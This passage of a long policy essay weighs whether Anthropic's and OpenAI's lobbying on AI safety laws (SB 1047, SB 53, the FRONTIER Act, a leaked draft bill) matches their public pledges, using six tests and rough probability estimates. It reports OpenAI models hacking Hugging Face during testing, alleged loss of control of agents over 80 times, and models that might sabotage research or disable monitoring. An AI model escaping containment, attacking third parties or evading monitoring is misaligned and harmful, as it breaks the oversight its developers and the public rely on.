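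Such a study would need about 80 firms that kept their pledges and 80 that broke them to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, if 40% of one group and 20% of the other supported stricter rules. It would need more to compare firms with similar costs. Few industries have that many firms with measurable pledges, so researchers would probably have to combine several industries and several failed bills.

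## What do Anthropic's policy positions show?

Until someone runs such a study, outsiders have to judge firms one at a time. Anthropic is a good first case because it has written down what it wanted from lawmakers at almost every stage. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 to develop AI safely. It has since asked for mandatory safety tests, asked California to soften a safety bill, supported laws that mainly require disclosure, and asked for mandatory tests again.

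### Two letters on SB 1047

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that powerful new AI models should have to pass safety tests before release, as cars and airplanes do. No such bill was close to passing. The first real test of that position was California's SB 1047 in 2024, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. An early version also created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue over poor precautions before anyone was harmed.

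Anthropic wrote to a state lawmaker on 23 July 2024 that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted to remove the proposed new agency and limit most enforcement to cases where a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should punish bad results and let companies experiment with methods. That argument is reasonable for a young technology, but a penalty imposed after a catastrophe is a weak deterrent because the company may be bankrupt by then. It also leaves unpunished any company that breaks its pledge but happens to avoid a catastrophe.

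Lawmakers accepted several of the changes. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain of this. Accounts that say Anthropic opposed SB 1047 describe the July letter and omit the August one. The legislature passed the bill and Newsom vetoed it, as an article in Lawfare recounts.

The August letter was lukewarm, but Anthropic sent it while the governor was undecided and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. An insincere firm could have kept quiet and let them defeat it. But Anthropic had already helped remove the part of the bill that would have hurt an insincere firm most, so the letter is only moderate evidence of sincerity.

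### From disclosure to SB 53

In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in an op-ed quoted in *In 10 years, all bets are off*, and proposed a federal law that would make developers publish how they test their models. The next month Anthropic set out that proposal in more detail and warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive, because methods of testing AI go out of date within months.

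SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed on 8 September 2025, follows the same approach. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

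A *catastrophic risk* under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state can't block a model that poses such a risk. Developers write their own plans and may revise them if they publish the changes and their reasons.

Anthropic was already doing most of what SB 53 requires, so it had to change little to comply. An insincere developer could also have complied easily by writing an undemanding plan. Anthropic's endorsement still has some value as a signal of sincerity, because it came while the bill's fate was open and the large technology lobbying groups were fighting it. Amodei (2026) later listed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as three state laws that Anthropic had helped to pass.

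### The Advanced AI Framework

By June 2026, Amodei wanted an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse the release of a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that disclosure had been the right policy while the dangers were unclear, but that they had since become clear. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments and banks. He also promised money for the campaign and described Anthropic's proposals as first steps "to signal our seriousness".

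Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

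Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also need an independent evaluator with access to its most capable models and to the unredacted version of its latest risk report. The evaluator would publish a review and say where it disagreed with the company. Anthropic warned that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator, as banks could shop for good credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that a common fund could pay them.

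The Framework settles only some of the details of enforcement. Fines would rise with a company's global revenue, which would make them far more serious for a large developer than SB 53's $1 million, but the Framework doesn't give a percentage. It also leaves open how the government should block a model. One option would let an agency ban further releases if a developer skipped its evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator, or received a finding that its models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. Another would require the agency to ask a court for the ban.

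The Framework is strictest on preemption. It would have Congress leave state laws alone unless Congress passes a federal regime at least as strong as the Framework's strongest measures. Even then, federal law should override state law only on the specific matters it regulates, and courts should resolve any doubt in favor of the states. A firm that wanted a weak federal law to get rid of strong state ones would have had little reason to publish this condition.

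### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching a confidential draft bill to members of Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The company confirmed the same day that it was circulating a draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The 37-page text was last edited on 29 September and was unfinished. Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) reports that the text had blanks or brackets where the penalties should be and did not mention Anthropic.

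| | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress may override them only with a federal regime as strong as the Framework's strongest measures | Overrides state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Who can block a model | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal court in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request, for an initial 45 days |
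| Grounds for blocking | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Evaluators | Possibly licensed, rated, assigned at random or paid from a common fund | Register with Commerce; developers may pay them |

Anthropic defended the draft's harm threshold by pointing to its similarity to SB 53's, but SB 53 uses those figures to decide which risks a company must assess and report, while the draft uses them to decide when a court may stop a model. The draft also requires the danger to be imminent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people within the next two years. The expected toll is 200 deaths, four times the threshold, but a judge could easily decide that a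 2% chance over two years isn't imminent.

The court standard for blocking a model is demanding too. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than under existing law.

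Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, the problem the Framework had proposed to prevent. Commerce also couldn't set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning, a year earlier, about rules that can't keep up with the technology.

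Hashim concludes that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members had introduced in July, though he credits the draft with better provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. His comparison also shows that both proposals would preempt much the same state laws. Anthropic's draft adds the ban on states suspending a model themselves.

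### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and answers a reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the Framework's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see passed. He promised to revise the language on preemption. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that didn't limit regulation by either the states or the federal government.

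If Cimino was right about Congress, a sincere firm might also offer preemption to get a federal law passed. But the Framework had already made preemption conditional on a federal regime as strong as its own strongest measures, and the draft didn't meet that condition. Mowshowitz makes the related point that a firm's opening offer shows what it would accept, and that lawmakers usually weaken a bill as it moves through Congress.

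Cimino compared the draft's approach to blocking with the emergency powers in workplace safety law. Mowshowitz replied that workplace officials can get a restraining order without notifying the employer first, so the argument happens after the danger has stopped. He thinks AI needs at least that much, because some AI mistakes can't be undone.

The court standard has a more sympathetic explanation. Anthropic had already clashed with the Trump administration, and Mowshowitz himself says the government had in practice halted Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 without any formal procedure. A company in that position could want strict rules and still fear giving a hostile Commerce Department the power to enforce them. That explains the court's role well, but it doesn't explain why developers should be allowed to pay evaluators who certify themselves, since a common fund and random assignment would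 have protected Anthropic from political pressure just as well. It also doesn't explain why California should lose the power to suspend a dangerous model.

Anthropic's accounts of the draft bill have also changed. In October a spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". Within days, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of it. In early December Amodei said he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also acknowledged mistakes in the process.

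Amodei may well be telling the truth, since chief executives don't read everything their lobbyists write. In that case, the draft is weak evidence about Amodei's intentions, but it is still evidence about Anthropic, because a firm's sincerity depends on what the whole organization will do when keeping a pledge would hurt its business. If its lobbyists favor the company's commercial interests without the chief executive's knowledge, other departments may do the same.

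### What the campaign has cost

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That is large for a political donation, though it equals only about one day's sales at the $14 billion annual revenue rate the company reported in February 2026. Unlike an advertising campaign, paying to elect supporters of strict rules hurts an insincere firm beyond the money spent, because it makes those rules more likely. In the earlier model, each percentage point added to the chance of a strict rule raised the sincere firm's payoff by 0.5 and lowered the insincere firm's by 0.4.

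This reasoning holds only if the candidates would vote for strict rules. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature, probably would have. He ran for Congress in 2026 with the support of Anthropic-funded groups, and lost after heavy spending against him by opponents of AI regulation. Outsiders can't learn anything more about Anthropic's motives from his defeat, because what matters is the risk the company accepted when it gave the money. Bores's independence is some evidence about those motives, since he was among the critics of the leaked draft to whom Hashim links.

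Anthropic also drew hostility from the White House over its positions. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Such hostility is harmful to a company that sells to the government and depends on it for export policy, but Anthropic kept supporting state laws afterwards.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 concerned the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal was expensive and may be evidence of whether Anthropic keeps to its own terms of use, but the expense didn't result from lobbying for safety rules. Since the dispute, it has also been hard to tell how much of the administration's hostility is due to Anthropic's lobbying.

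### The case that Anthropic wants to capture its regulator

Sacks's accusation was easier to dismiss in 2025, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI. A year later, Anthropic was arguably in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a future group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China.

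Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it made its request. His newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf accepts that the concern may be genuine. He thinks Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned, and that outside monitors do little good unless the government can punish what they find.

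A slowdown could help the leader commercially. If Anthropic were six months ahead of a rival and a law halved everyone's speed, the rival would need a year to reach Anthropic's current position, and Anthropic could sell the better product for twice as long. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". At one time or another, Anthropic has proposed evaluators paid by the developers, a federal law that overrides state laws, and a ban on Chinese companies' use of American data centers. Together with a slowdown, these measures would suit an established American leader very well.

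Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination he had in mind was "legally challenging" and would need the government's help. Hanley and Rao (2026) raise a stronger objection in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Competitors who agree to hold back can make more money even if nobody is any safer. In the earlier example, where two firms each earned 900 at a price of 40, an agreement to restrict sales could raise the price to 55 and each firm's profit to about 1,013. If two AI developers agreed to release models more slowly, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the agreement protected the public from a disaster or only protected the developers' profits.

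Both arguments have weaknesses. The Framework's thresholds exempt small start-ups, so it is a poor tool for keeping them out. It is more likely to hurt developers just above the thresholds. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in revenue, but less than 0.5% of Anthropic's. A slowdown also hurts the leader, because the company whose models are the most useful for AI research loses the most when it can't use them.

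*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed such a limit on 30 November, under which a developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Anthropic has already adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed training its next model from November to January. A developer that wanted only to keep its lead would have done better to wait for a law that also slowed its rivals. But two weeks is a short time, and the delay also gave Anthropic a good example to cite in an essay.

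Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before offering shares to the public, adds little evidence on this question. Securities rules require companies to list anything that could seriously hurt their business, and regulation could hurt any AI developer, including one that wants more of it. A sincere firm and an insincere one are therefore almost equally likely to warn investors that new rules may be expensive. Such a warning neither contradicts Anthropic's requests for regulation nor shows that the company expects that regulation to hurt it.

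### Anthropic's record on the six tests

| Test | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost relative to rivals | Open | The rules would burden Anthropic, but a slowdown could also prolong its lead |
| 2. Specificity | Mostly passes | The Framework names who must do what and by when, but gives no size for the fines and no single method of blocking |
| 3. Influence | Passes in California, open in Congress | Its support came while SB 1047 and SB 53 were still undecided |
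| 4. Private conduct | Fails | The confidential draft was weaker than the public Framework |
| 5. Existing practice | Mostly passes | It already published risk reports and has since let in outside evaluators, but it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 |
| 6. Change in interests | Open | Its demands grew as its market position and the evidence of danger both changed |

The failure on private conduct deserves the most weight, because the draft is the only text in the record that Anthropic didn't write for the public. It isn't as damaging as a secret campaign against regulation would have been. The draft would still have created new federal duties, and Anthropic owned up to it at once, whereas Philip Morris told the press that it didn't back a bill it was quietly helping to promote. If 20% of sincere firms in Anthropic's position and 40% of insincere ones would have circulated such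 a draft, it should lower an observer's estimate from even odds to 33%. (Those percentages are guesses.)

In both the July 2024 letter and the leaked draft, Anthropic asked for milder rules than it had called for in general terms, once there was a bill to edit. Its five principles of November 2026 are stricter again. They would let the government block training and internal use as well as releases, through an administrative process. But they aren't a bill, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation that the new Democratic Congress passed. An insincere firm would call for strict rules in general and milder ones in a bill, but so might a sincere firm that had learned, while trying to write a law, how many ways it could go wrong.

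State lawmakers may provide a better test than Congress. Massachusetts has been considering a bill that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The bill has set Anthropic at odds with other big technology firms, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The leaked draft would have overridden such a law. Anthropic would undo some of the damage from the draft if it worked to pass the Massachusetts bill and stopped asking Congress to displace it.

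The last test is hard to apply because Anthropic's interests and the state of the technology changed together, as DuPont's interests and the ozone science did in 1986. When Anthropic was behind, it mostly asked for disclosure. It asked for binding tests and a slower pace after its models had become some of the best in the world and were shown to be capable of serious harm. Amodei's 2023 testimony favors the company, since he asked for mandatory testing when Anthropic was small and had far less to gain from a slower race. It would be more useful evidence if Anthropic fell behind again and still wanted everyone to slow down.

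## What do OpenAI's policy positions show?

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation more often than Anthropic has. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for licensing in 2023. The company then opposed or tried to soften several bills, and in 2026 it began asking for binding rules from both the states and Congress. Its models hacked Hugging Face during that last change, but the dates don't support attributing everything OpenAI has asked for since to the hack.

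### Positions from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should have an agency that can grant and revoke licenses for the most capable AI models. This proposal was stricter than any OpenAI made later. But Congress was not considering such a bill, so Altman risked little by proposing it.

The European Union did have a bill, the AI Act, and TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied officials to soften it. In a paper it sent them in 2022, the company argued that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though some uses of it might be. This is consistent with Altman's support for licensing, since GPT-3 was much weaker than the models he wanted licensed. Still, OpenAI was asking for fewer duties in a bill that was likely to pass, while the stricter law it supported had not been written.

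OpenAI went on to oppose California's SB 1047 in 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. His spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder determines the governor's decisions on AI.

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, Lehane asked California to accept the EU's code of practice or a federal safety agreement in place of its own rules. OpenAI had once tried to soften the European rules, but a week before the letter it announced that it would sign the code. It had also already agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models. California would therefore have counted OpenAI as compliant without OpenAI doing anything new.

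In the earlier model, a rule that developers can satisfy this way has no compliance cost, puts no burden on rivals and makes nobody safer. With *s*, *g* and *c* all at 0, sincere and insincere firms both gain 1 by backing it, so the letter is no evidence that OpenAI's pledges were sincere. It isn't strong evidence against them either, because duplicate rules waste money. Lehane also argued that states lack the classified information and expertise to test models for national security risks. That is true, but SB 53 as passed requires developers to publish and report, and doesn't require the state to test anything.

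Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes OpenAI making a blunter case for exempting small developers than Lehane's letter did: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The quote, which isn't in the published letter, matters for what came later because it shows that OpenAI understood in 2025 how compliance costs could protect it from smaller rivals.

### Matching laws, state by state

With Congress deadlocked, Lehane set out to get several large states to pass matching laws that would together work as a national standard, a strategy he calls "reverse federalism". He came close to describing forestalling when he told Politico that states like California were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose.

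OpenAI's lobbyists had substantial input into the laws that California and New York passed in 2025. Encode's Nathan Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed over his work on SB 53, told Politico that the company worked consistently to weaken that bill and SB 1047. He said it also got New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to water down the RAISE Act by bringing it closer to California's law. Calvin opposed OpenAI in these fights, but OpenAI's Lehane gave a similar account, saying the company had been particularly successful at shaping both states' laws through the governors.

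OpenAI's position in Illinois doesn't fit the pattern. In spring 2026, the company endorsed SB 315 before the state legislature had passed it. The bill requires outside audits of large AI developers as well as the disclosures that California and New York require. Calvin had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to drop the audits and copy the other two states. He called the endorsement a "deliberate reset", perhaps made because OpenAI had realized its earlier approach wasn't working.

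A firm that wanted only the weakest law it could get would have done what Calvin expected. The endorsement also came about two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, so the hack can't explain it.

### The June 2026 blueprint

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for federal law. Companies developing the most capable models would have to assess severe risks, publish their safety plans, protect unreleased models from theft and hire an outside auditor every year. Those that failed to comply would face penalties, but the plan gives no amounts.

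Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would also evaluate the most capable models before their release. It could recommend changes, but it couldn't approve or block a model. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, reports that Altman made the same case in Washington that week, urging lawmakers to spend more on government testing and to reject proposals that would make developers get approval before release.

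Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls the deadline "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". If CAISI can evaluate twelve models a year and developers finish fifteen, three models reach the public without an evaluation. Developers also know they are most likely to avoid an evaluation when the agency is busiest.

Khan grants that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers. Governments can also use licenses to apply political pressure, as Anthropic's trouble with the Trump administration suggests. Even so, an insincere developer would most regret a provision that lets the government block a release, and OpenAI asked for such a provision in 2023 but lobbied against it in 2026. Anthropic published its Framework eight days later and kept that provision in.

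OpenAI's plan would also have Congress override state laws on the same risks once the federal system was in place. Khan worries that Congress could override those laws first, which it can do in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop methods for measuring some of the risks, such as loss of control. In that case, developers could spend those years under weaker rules than they have now.

### The federal bills

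Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less. The largest developers would need an audit by a federally licensed organization within a year and every six months after that, twice as often as OpenAI had proposed. Fines for ignoring a single duty could reach $1 million a day.

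The draft would also bar states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how companies sell and use AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the clause would probably most affect the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. The clause is much narrower than the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025.

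The FRONTIER Act is a separate bill drawn from that draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) notes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July. The bill would set uniform national standards and impose heavier duties on larger developers, including audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After the Hugging Face hack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to add rules on containing models during testing and pressed for a committee vote in September, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

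Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse.

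### What changed after the Hugging Face hack

On 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the hack, Lehane (2026) was still warning states against "policy creep" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wanted them to keep to published safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, and to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

No rule required OpenAI to disclose the hack. The company's June plan wouldn't have required it either, because the plan's incident reporting covered only models already in use. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such hacks. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53.

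The monitoring that OpenAI wanted during training and testing would cover only conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face hack fits that description well, but a model that sabotaged its own developer's research or disabled the developer's monitoring would not. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, which might have covered some of those cases.

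California's legislative session had only days left, and The Next Web reported that it wasn't clear the changes could pass in time, so *p* was low. The request was still informative to OpenAI's critics. Calvin welcomed it because many policymakers hadn't realized that a model could be dangerous before its release.

On 9 September Lehane called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. Weeks earlier he had said he expected such a law in early 2027, after a new Congress arrived. He also wrote that the industry needed shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he didn't say who would enforce them. He referred readers to the June plan, which gives the government no power to block anything.

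Some coverage made the proposal sound stricter than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists a compulsory alignment test before deployment among OpenAI's demands, but in Lehane's text, it is a test OpenAI had introduced for its own model Astra.

Lehane endorsed four California bills the same day. All four had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed two of them at about the same time. By Lehane's description, only one would put duties on OpenAI itself: SB 1119, which requires age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots. The others set up a process for approving independent AI assessors, regulate AI auditors, and require DNA sellers to screen orders. A company that meant to break its pledges on catastrophic risk could have supported all four. (The endorsements weren't quite worthless, because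 a governor can veto a bill, as Newsom had with SB 1047.)

On 15 September Lehane backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audit requirement. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was OpenAI's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. OpenAI had already called for compulsory federal audits in June, so the only new element was its support for an actual bill. Large developers also already had to have audits after Illinois passed SB 315. A federal requirement would therefore have added little to OpenAI's costs, and might have reduced them if Congress also overrode the state laws.

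Each request would have applied to a different group of developers.

| | What OpenAI wanted | Who would have to do more | Who would be exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Licenses for the most capable models | Developers of those models | Developers of weaker models |
| August 2025 | Credit for signing the EU code or a federal agreement | Large developers that had signed neither | OpenAI and other signers, and small developers |
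| June 2026 | Federal audits, and evaluations that can't block a release | Large developers of the most capable models | Start-ups, researchers, and companies building on other developers' models |
| 21 August 2026 | Monitoring during training and testing | Developers covered by SB 53 | Developers below SB 53's thresholds |
| 9 September 2026 | Mandatory national rules | A "handful" of well-funded laboratories | Start-ups, small developers and most open models |
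| 15 September 2026 | The audits in the FRONTIER Act | The largest AI companies | Smaller developers |

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is suing under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The penalties are $2,500 per violation, so the order he wants, which would force OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, probably matters more to a company of its size.

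*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports further allegations that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has this problem and that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

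If the allegation about the subpoenas is true, OpenAI was asking lawmakers to require disclosure while withholding information from the state's attorney general. That would count only slightly against its sincerity, because most companies facing a possible lawsuit let their lawyers decide what to hand over. If 60% of sincere firms and 80% of insincere ones would have responded the same way, an observer who started at 50% should lower the probability of sincerity only to 43%. The claim that OpenAI ignored signs of earlier escapes would be more serious if Bonta can prove it, because it concerns what the company did when nobody outside was watching.

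### Learning, reputation or a barrier to entry

OpenAI may have changed its position because it learned its models were more dangerous than it thought. If so, one would expect its new requests to match the new evidence, and the company to take the same precautions itself without waiting for a law. The August request closely matches the evidence. In June OpenAI wanted incident reports only for models in use, and after two models in testing caused an incident, it wanted rules for models in testing.

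OpenAI also began devoting computing power to the precaution. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI wrote in its August post that the safeguards needed "substantial engineering work" and "meaningful compute". A company has reason to exaggerate a sacrifice, but an auditor could check a specific figure like 20%.

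New evidence of danger explains OpenAI's position on blocking releases less well. A company that had just failed to contain its own models might have questioned whether developers should make the final decision to release them. OpenAI said in August that a national law should include some way to pause development, but it hasn't withdrawn its objection to government approval.

If OpenAI mainly wanted to repair its reputation, we would expect it to make public, well-timed requests that required little sacrifice. Much of its record fits this pattern. The company supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, asked for the amendment near the end of the session, and endorsed four bills that had already passed. In September Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it. Before the hack, he had told Politico that strong state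 rules could help reverse growing public opposition to AI.

OpenAI had many critics to answer, including a group of state attorneys general who demanded more information about the hack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But concern for its reputation doesn't explain why the company would slow its research with expensive monitoring that the public can't see. It also doesn't explain the Illinois endorsement very well, since OpenAI could have gotten nearly as much credit for backing a copy of California's law.

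OpenAI has almost always asked for exemptions for small developers. If it wanted to keep out new competitors, we would expect it to seek rules that cost small developers proportionally more, with few exemptions. It has also asked Congress not to burden most open models, which anyone can download and run. These models are cheap competitors to ChatGPT, and Lehane himself had named them as the main source of future AI attacks, so a company that only wanted to hurt its rivals would have had a good excuse to seek restrictions on them.

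The barrier may come later, when a start-up tries to join the leading developers. Khan compares audits and evaluations at that point to a "tollbooth", and points out that OpenAI's plan doesn't say where the threshold would be or who would pay. How much the requirements favor large developers depends on how much of the cost is fixed. Suppose monitoring takes $50 million of engineering work plus 20% of a developer's spending on the computing it covers (only the 20% is OpenAI's figure). A developer that spends $5 billion on this computing would pay $1.05 billion, or 21%, while one that spends $250 million would pay $100 million, or 40%. That favors the larger developer, but far less than a flat fee would, because much of the cost rises with use.

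Regardless of its size, OpenAI would also gain because it already pays for monitoring. A law would add little to its costs but about 20% to those of a rival that doesn't monitor. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to want the rule, but only because it took the precaution first. A sincere company in its position would have the same reason, and so would an insincere one that planned to stop monitoring once the law passed.

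All three motives probably played some part. Learning best explains the content of the August request, and reputation explains the timing of most of the endorsements. A wish to keep out small start-ups explains the least, though a wish to burden other leading developers is harder to rule out.

### Donations by OpenAI's president

Leading the Future is a network of political action committees that campaigns against state AI rules. Its funders include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network spent well over $1 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and has pledged $5 million for the governor's race in Florida. The Next Web stresses that the money is Brockman's, not OpenAI's, and that the company's policy staff were backing state bills in California.

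Critics sometimes treat these donations as OpenAI's real policy. That goes too far, since an executive may spend his own money on causes his employer doesn't share. But they aren't irrelevant, because the president of a company has a say in whether it keeps an expensive promise. Suppose that 20% of sincere companies and 30% of insincere ones would have a president who gave money like this. The donations should then lower an observer's estimate from 50% to 40%. If the company itself had given the money, and only 5% of sincere companies but 25% of insincere ones would do that, the estimate should fall to 17%. (These percentages are guesses.)

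The donations are also compatible with OpenAI's public position. The Next Web observes that the company may care about which rules states pass, not whether they pass any. OpenAI had supported the final RAISE Act, which Hochul had brought closer to California's law, while Leading the Future was attacking the author of the stricter original bill.

### OpenAI's record on the six tests

| Test | Result | Main reason |
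|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost relative to rivals | Mostly fails | Most of its requests would add little to what it already does or what state law already requires |
| 2. Specificity | Mixed | The August request names the conduct to monitor, but the June plan has no thresholds or fines |
| 3. Influence | Passes in Illinois, mostly fails elsewhere | It usually gave its support after a bill had passed or when time was short |
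| 4. Private conduct | Fails up to 2025, open since | It worked to weaken bills in California and New York |
| 5. Existing practice | Passes on monitoring | It began paying for monitoring before any law required it, though only after the hack |
| 6. Change in interests | Open | Its support for audits came before the hack, but most of its other new requests came after |

OpenAI fails on private conduct about as badly as Anthropic does. OpenAI's lobbying went further because it helped defeat SB 1047, but Anthropic's confidential draft contradicted stricter proposals that Anthropic had published only four months earlier. If an insincere firm was twice as likely as a sincere one to lobby as OpenAI did, the same ratio used for Anthropic's draft, an observer who started at even odds should lower the probability that OpenAI's pledges are sincere to 33%.

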